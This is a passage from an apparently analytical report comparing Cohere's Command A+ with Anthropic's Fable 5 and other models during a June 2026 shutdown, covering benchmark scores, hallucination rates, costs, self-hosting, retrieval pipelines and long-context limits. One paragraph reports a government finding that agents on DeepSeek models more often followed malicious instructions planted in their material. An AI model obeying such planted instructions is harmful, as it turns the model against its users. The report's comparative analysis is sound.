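Command A+ had the best non-hallucination rate of any model tested at the time, about three percentage points ahead of the next. Fable 5 ranked fifteenth. Artificial Analysis said Command A+ "knows its limits", which is fair in one respect. It gave about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions, against Fable 5's 22, and a wrong answer that sounds confident can do a company more harm than no answer.

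But the non-hallucination rate behind this ranking covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and Command A+ had many more of those. When Command A+ answered, it was wrong more often than right, so a user would still have had to check every answer. A model that declined every question would have had a perfect non-hallucination rate and a score of 0, better than Command A+'s −4.

The overall score can mislead in the other direction. When the benchmark was new, only three leading models scored above 0, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, which works out to a score of about −10. Command A+ scored higher with less than a quarter as many right answers. Whether it would have been more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

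Command A+ may know few facts partly because it was made small enough to fit on two chips. Artificial Analysis finds that larger open-weight models generally answer more of these questions correctly, and it suggested that Fable 5's result might mean the model is bigger than Anthropic's earlier public ones. But size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B has little more than half as many parameters as Command A+ and had an accuracy similar to Claude Haiku 4.5's 16%. Caution probably explains some of the difference, since a model that rarely guesses gets fewer answers right by luck.

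All of these questions require the model to answer from memory. A company that supplies its own documents relies much less on the model's memory. It still needs the model to indicate when the documents don't contain the answer. Command A+'s caution might help with that, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test it.

### Answers that came from Opus 4.8

Fable 5's scores include some answers written by Opus 4.8, because most evaluators let that model answer when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a test question. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of the questions in each of Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience. It happened on only 2% of the professional tasks in GDPval-AA, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

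These rates are too low to explain the gap with Cohere. Even if Opus 4.8 had answered every flagged question on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, Fable 5 would have earned at least 44 of its 53 points by itself, four times Command A+'s total.

The effect was much larger on some science tests. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, and then with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the overall Vals score barely changed, from about 75.1% to 74.9%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, losing Opus 4.8's answers lowered the score by about 38 points, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

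The lower figure matters because some customers would have had a similar experience. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the fallback to Opus 4.8 was automatic in Anthropic's own apps but not in its API. Developers who had not turned it on received a refusal. Command A+ scored about 76% on GPQA Diamond in Artificial Analysis' tests, so a company that sent such questions to Fable 5 through the API without the fallback might have got more right answers from Cohere. But it could have fixed this by turning on the fallback or calling Opus 4.8 directly.

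Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had a similar problem. It reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Opus 4.8 sometimes took over halfway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on diverted tasks. The two sets of tasks may not have been equally difficult, so the difference is only a rough measure of how much the fallback lowered the pass rate.

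Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't intervene, which suggests that the blended scores understate the underlying model's ability. For Fable 5's customers, though, the blended score is a better measure of the service they received. It slightly overstates what they lost in the shutdown, because they could still get the answers that came from Opus 4.8.

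The classifiers and the 30-day retention rule also left gaps in the evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose well-known test measures abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept copies of its private questions. Other evaluators withheld confidential prompts for the same reason. Anyone could test Command A+ on their own machines without showing Cohere the questions.

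### What an average can tell one company

If a company knew only that a job was difficult and had not tested either model on it, it should have expected Fable 5 to do better, given its 28-point lead across ten varied tests. The index is much weaker evidence of whether Command A+ would have been good enough. Artificial Analysis cautions that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". It mainly tests English text, and the firm measures performance in other languages separately.

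Command A+ scored 37, which is 57% of Fable 5's 64.9, but this does not mean it could do 57% of the same company work.

The total also depends on the weight given to each test. In version 4.1, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 8% of the index and non-hallucination for 4%. Using Fable 5's September figures, its lead in accuracy is worth about 4.5 points and Command A+'s lead in non-hallucination about 2.0, so Fable 5 leads by 2.5 points on the two combined. If the weights were swapped, Command A+ would lead by about 1.7. A bank that worried mainly about false statements to customers could reasonably prefer the swapped weights, provided it would accept a model that declined most questions.

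The gap also grew with difficulty, from about 17 points on GPQA Diamond, when Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8, to 42 on Humanity's Last Exam. On still easier work, such as sorting emails by topic, both models might have been right nearly every time. But even a smaller gap can matter. On GPQA Diamond, Command A+ got about 24% of the questions wrong and Fable 5 about 7%, so a person correcting the answers would have had about three and a half times as many mistakes to find in Command A+'s.

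A company could learn more from testing Command A+ on a few dozen of its own past tasks than from any index. The people who normally check the work could mark the results without knowing which model had produced them. The company would have had only the Fable 5 answers it had saved before the shutdown, so Opus 4.8 was the more practical comparison. If the checkers found both models' work acceptable, the 28-point gap did not matter for that job, and the company could choose between them based on cost and control.

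## The case for other replacements, and where customers turned

Displaced customers had options besides Command A+ and waiting for Fable 5. Two American models that scored within five points of Fable 5 on the June index were still on sale. Several Chinese developers offered open-weight models that scored well above Command A+ and could also run on a customer's own machines. On this third view, Cohere was the natural choice only for buyers that refused both American and Chinese models, and even they could turn to the French company Mistral.

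### Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5

On 16 June, with Fable 5 switched off, Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.8 first among the available models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 second, one point behind. The firm had also begun publishing the average cost and time per task in its index.

| | Index, version 4.1 | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Professional work (GDPval-AA, Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | $3.25 | not given | 1818 |
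| Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 | 6.4 | 1638 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 | 3.7 | 1531 |

A few days earlier, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* had made a similar comparison on the previous version of the index. A full run cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 64.9, which was 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8's 61.4. By that measure, a customer who went back to Opus 4.8 halved its bill and lost very little performance.

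The 5.7% figure is a weak measure of what a particular customer lost. A model can average slightly higher by doing every task a little better, or by finishing a few tasks that the other model can't finish at all, and finishing those extra tasks may be worth far more than double the price. GDPval-AA suggests that some of Fable 5's advantage was of this second kind. In the version The Decoder used, which stopped a model after 100 turns, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 42 Elo points, enough for judges to prefer its work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis then raised the limit to 250 turns, and the lead grew to 180 points, or about 74%. The firm changed the judging models and reset the scale at the same time, so the longer limit may explain only part of the increase, but the increase does fit Anthropic's claim about long tasks. The 5.7% figure is probably about right for a customer that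 used Fable 5 to answer questions and draft documents, and probably too low for one that left it working unattended for hours.

Of the two available models, GPT-5.5 was the better value on average, costing 44% less per task than Opus 4.8 and taking a little over half the time. Opus 4.8 was stronger on professional work, where its 107-point lead means judges should prefer its output about 65% of the time. It was also much easier to adopt, because Fable 5's customers already had Anthropic accounts, contracts and working prompts, and many could switch by changing the model's name in their software. Switching to GPT-5.5 meant adding a second supplier and rewriting some prompts, but it made customers less dependent on Anthropic.

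Cohere replies that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are both American models. The Commerce Department could have sent Anthropic a second letter about Opus 4.8, or OpenAI one about GPT-5.5. A customer who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI gained some protection against a dispute between the US government and one company, but none against a general policy of restricting advanced models. GPT-5.5 was close enough to Fable 5 in ability that such a policy might well have covered both.

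The reply is strongest for customers outside the United States, since the order targeted foreign nationals. But Opus 4.8 remained available throughout the nineteen-day shutdown, and a foreign company that used it lost nothing by doing so. The risk of a second order was a better reason to keep another model ready than to accept worse results every day.

### The Chinese open-weight models

Artificial Analysis' June ranking put four Chinese models at the top of the open-weight field: DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 with 44 points each, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 with 43 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro with 42. Comparing them with Command A+ requires the earlier version of the index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) preserves that version's ranking of 7 June. Mistral's best model that month, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 39.2 on the earlier version, according to Design for Online's *Mistral*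 (2026), and 30 on the newer one, according to Artificial Analysis' Japanese comparison page, *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3*.

| Model | Country | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | United States | 64.9 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8 | United States | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 60.2 | 55 |
| MiniMax M3 | China | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | China | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 51.5 | 44 |
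| Kimi K2.6 | China | not found | 43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 39.2 | 30 |
| Command A+ | Canada | 37 | none published |

On version 4.0, the Chinese models scored 14 to 18 points above Command A+, which is at least half of the 28-point gap between Command A+ and Fable 5. VentureBeat found Command A+ competitive with DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics benchmarks, although it trailed the Chinese models on agentic coding and broad indexes.

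The Chinese models scored 7 to 12 points lower on the newer version, which had harder agentic tests, while the three American models scored about five points lower. The second column of scores is therefore more relevant for anyone replacing Fable 5 on long tasks. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored about nine points lower. If Command A+ dropped by the same amount, it would score about 28, about 16 points behind DeepSeek.

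Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, the strongest Chinese model of early June, scored 56.6 on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis did not list it among the leading open-weight models, although it outscored all of them, so its weights were evidently not public and customers could only rent access to it.

More choices arrived during the shutdown. According to a copy of a New Stack article on kapook.pages.dev, Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code on the day of the order, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 the next day. The article gets Fable 5's age wrong, so its dates should be treated with some caution. GLM-5.2 went to the top of the open-weight rankings, and Z.ai built it on chips from China's Huawei. Tom's Hardware considered this proof that a developer can produce such a model with Chinese hardware alone, though not that the chips match Nvidia's. That is an attraction for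 a buyer worried about American export controls, because Z.ai's next model does not depend on American chips either.

#### Four cents a task

DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per index task and Fable 5 cost $3.25, about 81 times as much. For work where a company could use either, such as sorting a million customer messages, it would choose DeepSeek because of the price.

The lower price matters less where people check the results. The saving of $3.21 per task pays for just under four minutes of an employee who costs $50 an hour. Fable 5 is cheaper if the weaker model's mistakes add more than four minutes of checking and correction to the average task, and a lawyer could easily spend that long on one doubtful clause.

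The four-cent price also belongs to a hosted service, and self-hosting is far more expensive at ordinary volumes because these models are so large. Willison (2026) gives 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.2 and 1.7 trillion for the August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. With half a byte per parameter, and ignoring the extra memory that a working system needs:

- GLM-5.2 takes 753 billion × 0.5 bytes = 377 GB, or at least five H100s
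- DeepSeek V4 Pro takes 1,700 billion × 0.5 bytes = 850 GB, or at least eleven H100s

Companies usually buy or rent H100s in servers of eight, so a model of DeepSeek's size would need two servers. At the spot-market price of $2.50 an hour for each chip, those sixteen H100s cost $28,800 for a 30-day month, while the two that can hold Command A+ cost $3,600. A host charging four cents a task would run 720,000 tasks for $28,800. Very few displaced customers could have run their own copy of DeepSeek's model at that low a price per task.

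This was the best argument for Command A+ over the Chinese models in June, but it weakened quickly. By 17 August, according to Willison, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index then in use, one point behind both GLM-5.2 and the new DeepSeek. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB of memory at 16 bits, so it fits on a single H100.

Licences were a smaller obstacle. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with almost no conditions. Moonshot's licence for the original Kimi K2 added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. Customers would still have needed to check the terms of each release, because they vary.

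### Who could not use a Chinese model

Many governments and some companies had already restricted Chinese models, mostly through measures against DeepSeek in early 2025. Whether self-hosting avoids a restriction depends on its purpose.

Some authorities worried about data reaching China. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the company's explanations of its practices inadequate. The following month, South Korea's foreign and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers. Self-hosting addresses this worry, since a downloaded model on a machine without an internet connection cannot send data to its developer. Microsoft also treated DeepSeek's app differently from a model hosted outside DeepSeek's control. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees could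 not use the app. Microsoft was then offering DeepSeek's R1 model to customers on its own cloud.

Using a host outside China avoids both Chinese servers and the cost of sixteen GPUs. But customers have to trust the host with their data, and an American host is subject to American orders.

Other rules depend on who developed the model, wherever it runs. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from government systems and devices. A downloaded model is arguably a product, so an agency could hardly install one without asking first. The order did not name MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai, but an official who knew of it would probably have asked about them too. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. The listing does not prohibit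 using Z.ai's models, but a cautious compliance department may avoid them anyway.

Self-hosting helps least when the worry is the model's behaviour, because any bias or hidden weakness comes with the downloaded weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. The centre belongs to a government that promotes American AI, and it tested models much older than V4 Pro, so the exact ratio is not a reliable guide to the models of June 2026. A customer could run similar tests on a newer model, but no test can prove that a model, including Command A+ or Fable 5, has no hidden weakness.

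A private company with no government work could often ignore these concerns or reassure itself by self-hosting, but defence ministries, public agencies and their contractors usually could not. Australian security agencies and South Korean organisations had both lost access to Anthropic's cyber models in June, so some of the customers that most needed a non-US substitute were poorly placed to choose a Chinese one.

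### Cohere or Mistral

Cohere and Mistral had been selling to this kind of buyer well before the shutdown. *Cohere and Mistral see the upside* (Hemmadi, 2025) quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that being neither American nor Chinese "is an asset for us", and that customers need to hold the on and off button themselves. Frosst said much the same about being Canadian. Mistral's customers included the French defence ministry, the telecoms company Orange, the oil company TotalEnergies and the insurer Axa, and it was working with Singapore's defence ministry to train a model on the country's laws and culture. Cohere's customers included the Royal Bank of Canada and Bell, and it was working with the Korean company LG CNS on a system for South Korea's foreign ministry, one of the ministries that had blocked DeepSeek. Cohere's agreements with the Canadian and British governments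 were non-binding at that point.

Cohere's and Mistral's best models were close in ability. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* judged them roughly level. The hosting company LLMBase republishes Artificial Analysis' results for the French model in *Mistral*, and most of them can be compared with the results Artificial Analysis published for Command A+. Cohere itself reported Command A+'s 85% on the customer-service test.

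| | Command A+ | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | 37 | 39.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 76% | 74.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11% | 12.8% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 38% | 39.6% |
| Programming in a terminal (Terminal-Bench Hard) | 25% | 33.3% |
| Customer-service agent (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 85% | 94.2% |
| Most it can read at once | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
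| Parameters, total | 218 billion | 128 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 25 billion | 128 billion |

The models were nearly equal on questions with a single answer. Mistral's did better at the two tasks that require using tools over many steps, and it could read documents twice as long. Its overall lead is too small to rely on. On the much harder autumn index, Artificial Analysis gives Command A+ a score of 6, while its *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析* gives Mistral's model 5 on what appears to be the same version of the index.

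The practical differences were larger. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* describes a dense model, which does about five times as much computation per token as Command A+. Artificial Analysis measured about 140 tokens a second from Mistral's model, half the speed it had measured for Cohere's before release. But Mistral's model needs less memory. At 4 bits its parameters would take 64 GB and fit on one H100, which would be an option if such heavy compression did not damage the customer's results.

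Cohere's Apache 2.0 licence suited large companies better than Mistral's modified MIT licence. The AI Bench's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) notes that Mistral's licence, unlike Apache 2.0, allows commercial use only below a revenue threshold. A big bank or manufacturer would probably have needed a separate agreement with Mistral before running the downloaded model.

For a customer that needed a replacement in June, though, Mistral was easier to start using. It charged $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written, so the summary of 100,000 tokens of documents that cost $1.10 with Fable 5 would have cost about 17 cents. The customer could work out its bill in advance and send its full traffic the same week. It could do neither with Cohere's API, which had no listed price and was rate-limited. Over only nineteen days, that difference probably mattered more than any benchmark result.

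European public bodies may have had another reason to choose Mistral. *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026) notes that Europe's cloud act defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a definition nobody has yet tested. Cohere had recently bought the German developer Aleph Alpha, but a German subsidiary of a Canadian company might not qualify. Canadian buyers could use the same reasoning to favour Cohere.

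So Cohere was a reasonable choice for buyers that ruled out both American and Chinese models, particularly large buyers that wanted to run the model themselves. At least one other option open to them was probably better on long tasks.

### Enquiries, usage and contracts

Pineau reported a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses, and BetaKit reported that Cohere was also hearing from investors looking for advice. Another Toronto AI company, Augure, reported a large increase in emails and requests after Fable 5 went offline. Neither company gave a figure.

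Both are easy to believe, but an enquiry takes only one email. Some senders were probably gathering information for a board meeting, or looking for a quote to use in negotiations with Anthropic. Those who meant to buy still had to get through testing, approval and a contract, which can take a bank or government department months. Augure, a much less prominent company, had a similar surge, which suggests that people were contacting every Canadian supplier they could find, and that any one supplier could expect to win only some of them.

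Developers who build their own software could move faster. A week into the shutdown, The AI Daily Brief said they had gone "from mourning to MacGyvering". They were trying Kimi's new coding model. They were also experimenting with combinations of models, using software to route each request to a suitable one, to see whether they could approach Fable 5's performance at an acceptable price.

OpenRouter traffic gives a rough measure of how many customers left Anthropic. The token counts for Anthropic and GLM below are each week's total multiplied by the developer's share.

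| Week in June | All tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share | GLM's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% | 0 |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion | 0% | 0 |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% | 1.5 trillion |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion | 6.7% | 2.1 trillion |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 6% after the shutdown and remained well above its level in the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share fell by three percentage points, partly because total traffic was growing. The most likely explanation is that most of Fable 5's users on OpenRouter went back to Opus 4.8 or another Claude model. GLM gained about four times as many tokens in its first week as Anthropic lost, so most of GLM's growth must have come from elsewhere.

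These figures are limited because Fable 5 was available for only about half of the second week, and because they exclude large companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider. But OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes, much faster than a bank can. If so few of them switched, it is hard to believe that large companies left en masse within the nineteen days.

Chinese models were gaining users for reasons other than the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the week before were from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese models held the top five places by mid-July, and attributes the shift to companies leaving expensive models for cheaper ones. In late August, Fortune (2026) reported signs of growing business interest,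 encouraged by Moonshot's new Kimi K3 and by prices as low as $0.15 per million input tokens for a small GLM model. The shutdown may have prompted some companies to switch, but Chinese models were cheaper both before and after it.

Cohere's impressive later results are hard to connect with June. Dina (2026) reports in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September. The company said it had 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier. That implies only about 15 the year before, so the count probably leaves out many smaller users. In October Cohere completed the first part of a funding round in which it hoped to raise up to C$7 billion, with the Canadian government among the investors.

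Cohere was already growing fast before the shutdown. *Cohere tells investors its revenues have hit US$240M rate* (Hemmadi, 2026) gives recurring revenue of $240 million for the end of 2025, up from a reported $100 million in May of that year. Sales were growing by more than 50% a quarter, which would put September 2025 at around $160 million. An increase of 165% on that comes to about $424 million in September 2026. On this estimate, Cohere added roughly $20 million a month both between May and December 2025 and in the first nine months of 2026. A large boost from the shutdown ought to be visible in these figures, but the inputs are too approximate to rule out a modest one, and contracts signed over the summer may not have counted by September.

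No customer appears to have said publicly that it moved work from Fable 5 to Cohere, or that it signed with Cohere because of the June order. Dina lists Bell, the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank, Fujitsu and the accounting firm PwC among Cohere's customers. Bell and the Royal Bank had signed up by October 2025, before the June order. PwC announced its alliance with Cohere in October 2026, three months after Fable 5 returned.

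Fable 5's return on 1 July removed the most urgent reason to switch. A company halfway through testing a replacement could get its old model back by changing a setting, so any further spending on the replacement would have been insurance against another order. Keeping two H100s on standby for Command A+ would cost about $43,000 a year at spot prices, before staff. That might be cheap for a bank, but the bank would have to compare it with Opus 4.8, which had been a free and better backup throughout June. Command A+ would be needed only if a future order also covered Anthropic's other models, and probably OpenAI's as well. Foreign governments and companies that run essential services had reason to take that possibility seriously, but their purchases also take the longest to appear in suppliers' revenue.

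## Searching documents, serving customers and working in many languages

Cohere built Command A+ to answer questions from company documents, serve customers and work in many languages, so these were the jobs where it had the best chance of replacing Fable 5. The published tests suggest it could have taken over a lot of ordinary document search. They give much less reason to think it could have handled financial analysis, or customer service with no human to step in.

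### How a model answers from a company's files

A language model knows nothing about a company's travel policy or draft contracts unless somebody gives it the text. **Retrieval-augmented generation**, or RAG, automates this. Software searches the company's files for relevant passages and puts them in the model's prompt along with the question. In June 2026 Cohere sold a model for each stage: Embed 4 for searching, Rerank 4 for sorting the results and Command A+ for writing the answer. The process works like this:

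1. Software cuts every document into short passages. Cohere's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* recommends about 400 words each.
2. Embed turns each passage into a **vector**, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embed 4's lists had between 256 and 1,536 numbers, according to Cohere's *Announcing Embed Multimodal v4*. The company stores them as an index and updates it when files change.
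3. When someone asks a question, Command A+ writes one or more search queries, and Embed turns each query into a vector of the same length.
4. The software compares the query's vector q with each passage's vector p by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results: score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ. A higher score means a closer match in meaning.
5. Rerank compares the query directly with each of the best-scoring passages and sorts them again, as Oracle's *Cohere Rerank 4* explains.
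6. Command A+ receives the question and the top few passages, and writes an answer with citations.

Reranking helps because Embed turns each passage into a vector before anyone has asked a question, so the same vector has to work for every query. Rerank scores a passage against the actual query, but running it on every passage in a large archive would be too slow.

A Cohere tutorial uses ten passages from an invented company's staff guide as an example. A new employee asks how to get to know their teammates. Embed ranks a passage on team-building activities first, with a score of 0.31, followed by one on proposing new ideas (0.22) and one on joining the company's Slack channels (0.21). Rerank moves the Slack passage to first and team-building to second, and the software discards the rest. Command A+ then suggests joining the Slack channels and going to the monthly outings and weekly game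 nights. The tutorial uses Embed 5 and Rerank 5, which came out after the shutdown, but the steps are the same.

A real company might have millions of passages instead of ten, and Command A+ cannot use a passage that the search has missed. Much of the answer's quality therefore depends on Embed and Rerank. Embed 4 was well suited to messy company archives because it could process tables, charts and handwritten scans in over 100 languages, about 200 pages at a time, according to The Decoder's *Cohere releases Embed 4, a multimodal model for enterprise document search*. But Cohere's *Embed 5 and Rerank 5 Are Now Available on OpenRouter* reports major gains over Embed 4 on financial filings and visually rich documents, which matter to banks and law firms.

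A company can also use different vendors' models for searching and for writing answers. One that used Cohere to search its files and Fable 5 to write the answers lost only the writing stage on 12 June, and could have moved that stage to Opus 4.8. Cohere's strength in search was a good reason to buy Embed and Rerank, but it didn't justify choosing Command A+ to write the answers.

Anyone could download Command A+ without asking Cohere, but customers who want to run Rerank 5 on their own premises are referred to Cohere's sales team. If Cohere offered the June versions of its search models the same way, a company that hosted the whole system itself would have needed either a contract with Cohere for the search stages or search models from another developer.

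### Tying each claim to a passage

Cohere trains its models to cite their sources as they answer. According to Cohere's *RAG Citations*, each citation includes the cited words, their start and end positions in the answer, and the documents that support them. In Cohere's example, the answer is that emperor penguins live only in Antarctica. One citation links "Emperor penguins" to a passage about the tallest penguins, and another links "Antarctica" to a passage about habitats.

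Command A+ produces these links as part of its text. Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4* explains that the model writes one tag before the supported words and another after them, with numbers in the closing tag that identify the search and the result. If a sales database returns a total of 10,000 and a count of 250, the model can tag both numbers in its answer with the same database result. The customer's software then turns the tags into clickable links. Developers who run their own copy have to switch citations on.

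Developers using Cohere's API can choose when the model adds citations. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer and then matches citations to it. In "fast" mode, it inserts them while writing, which is quicker but slightly less precise.

Citations make answers much quicker to check. A lawyer can confirm a date by reading one 400-word passage instead of searching a whole file. But the model chooses its own citations, so it can cite a passage that does not support the claim, and Cohere's documentation gives no rate for this error. Cohere warns that RAG "does not guarantee accuracy", because the documents may be wrong or out of date and the model may still invent things. Citations also don't show what an answer has left out, which is a bigger problem when the files are long.

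### A case file too long for Command A+

Sources disagree about how much text Command A+ can read at once. Artificial Analysis lists a context window of 192,000 tokens, but it probably added the 64,000-token maximum output to the 128,000-token window that Cohere specifies. Microsoft's *Cohere command a plus 05 2026* also gives 128,000, which is the figure customers should use when deciding how many documents will fit.

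Suppose a law firm has a case file of 600,000 tokens, or about 900 pages. Fable 5 could read all of it at once for $6, and Opus 4.8 could do the same for $3. The file is 4.7 times the size of Command A+'s 128,000-token window, so Command A+ would need a search to select which parts to read.

At 400 words each, or roughly 530 tokens, the file contains about 1,100 passages. Command A+ could hold at most 240 of them, about a fifth of the file. For many questions that is far more than enough:

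| Question | What the model has to see | Would searching work? |
|---|---|---|
| When can the landlord end the lease? | One clause and any definitions it relies on | Usually |
| What did the two surveyors conclude about the roof? | A few passages from two reports | Usually |
| Do the invoices add up to the amount claimed? | Every invoice | Often not |
| Does any email contradict the witness statement? | Potentially any passage | Often not |
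| Does the file lack any mention of a warranty? | The whole file | Not reliably |

The difference comes from how many passages the search has to find. If it has a 95% chance of finding any given passage, it will usually find a single clause, but it will find all forty invoices needed for a total only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰), assuming the misses are independent. Real misses tend to cluster, for example when all of one supplier's invoices are bad scans, so 13% is only a rough illustration. But even one missing invoice makes the total wrong, even if every citation in the answer is correct.

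The firm could avoid the search by giving Command A+ the whole file in five or six parts. This would work well for the invoices, because the model could list the amounts in each part and a spreadsheet could add them up. Contradictions are harder because the model has to see both passages together. The firm could cut the file into ten parts of 60,000 tokens and load every possible pair, with each pair leaving a little space for instructions. There are 45 pairs, so the model would read 45 × 120,000 = 5.4 million tokens, nine times the length of the file. Someone would then have to combine 45 sets of findings. That might be acceptable for an important case on the firm's own chips, but it is a lot of work to replace one $6 request.

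Fitting the whole file in the window does not guarantee a right answer either. Anthropic tested this with GraphWalks, which fills the window with a list of links between random codes. The easier version asks the model to find every code that links directly to a given one, and the harder version asks it to follow the links outwards for a set number of steps and list the codes they lead to. The scores combine the share of correct codes the model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

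| GraphWalks task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 256,000 tokens | 99.96% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Following links, 256,000 tokens | 91.1% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| Direct links, 1 million tokens | 97.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Following links, 1 million tokens | 79.4% | 68.1% | 45.4% |

All three models found direct links more reliably than they followed chains, and they did worse as the text grew. Opus 4.8 almost matched Mythos 5 on direct links at 256,000 tokens but fell 14 points behind at a million. Although the test's random codes are not much like a case file, these results were a reason for a firm that went back to Opus 4.8 to check answers about very long files more carefully than before. Every version of the test was too long for Command A+.

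Command A+ also had trouble with text that did fit in its context window. Opper, which sells access to many developers' models, lists its long-context reasoning score as 53%, a figure apparently taken from Artificial Analysis. So the firm should have selected only a few passages, even when there was space for more.

### Charts, scans and financial reports

Many company documents are scanned pages or slides full of charts, and a model has to interpret them as images. Command A+ was better at this than Cohere's earlier image model, Command A Vision. Cohere reports that scores rose from 65.3% to 75.1% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures and diagrams, and from 46.9% to 52.7% on the reasoning questions in CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers.

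Anthropic's models scored far higher:

| Test | Command A+ | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 75.1% | Fable 5: 89.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, a harder version | 63% | Opus 4.6: 77.3% |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 52.7% | Mythos 5: 88.9%; Opus 4.8: 80.5% |
| GDP.pdf, all conditions met | 1% | Fable 5: 29.8%; Opus 4.8: 22.5% |

Vals AI measured Fable 5's MMMU score, with Opus 4.8 answering any questions that Fable 5 refused. The MMMU-Pro score for Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, comes from LLM Stats' *Claude Opus 4.6 vs Command A+* (2026). The testers did not all use the same settings, so small differences in scores mean little, but most of the differences here are large. Artificial Analysis also measured 63% for Command A+ on MMMU-Pro, between two small American models, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 59% and GPT-5.4 nano at 65%.

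CharXiv results give some idea of which jobs Command A+ could have handled. LLM Stats lists the model at 88% on descriptive questions, which ask about basic chart elements such as labels, and at 52.7% on questions that require combining several pieces of information. An insurer might have been satisfied using it to extract the title and axis labels from each chart in a report, but would have had to check nearly every answer about which of five trends had reversed.

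Surge AI's GDP.pdf test is closer to office work. It has 100 tasks based on real documents from fields such as finance, law and insurance, and a model passes a task only if it meets every condition an expert has set. Fable 5 failed seven out of ten tasks. Opper's 1% score for Command A+ may come from a different set-up, but it suggests the model could almost never finish such a task without a mistake. But this strict pass mark can hide a lot of partly correct work. When Anthropic counted the conditions separately in its own version of the test, Mythos 5 met 72.7% of them, and 87.6% when it could use software tools to examine the pages.

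Another test in Anthropic's system card suggests that converting page images to text could be a cheap way to reduce the loss from the shutdown. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions that require finding tables in old US Treasury bulletins and calculating from them. When the data company Databricks gave models the pages as images, Fable 5 scored 57.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.1%. When Anthropic supplied the same kind of material as extracted text, Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 66.2%. The newer model's lead over Opus 4.8 was therefore 9.8 percentage points with images but only 0.9 with text.

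A displaced customer could therefore have run its scans through text-extraction software, then used Opus 4.8 and lost very little. Extracting the text first would probably have helped Command A+ too, but nobody has published its score on this test. Cohere released its own extraction model, Parse, only after the shutdown, so in June the customer would have needed another company's software.

### Questions, spreadsheets and memory in North

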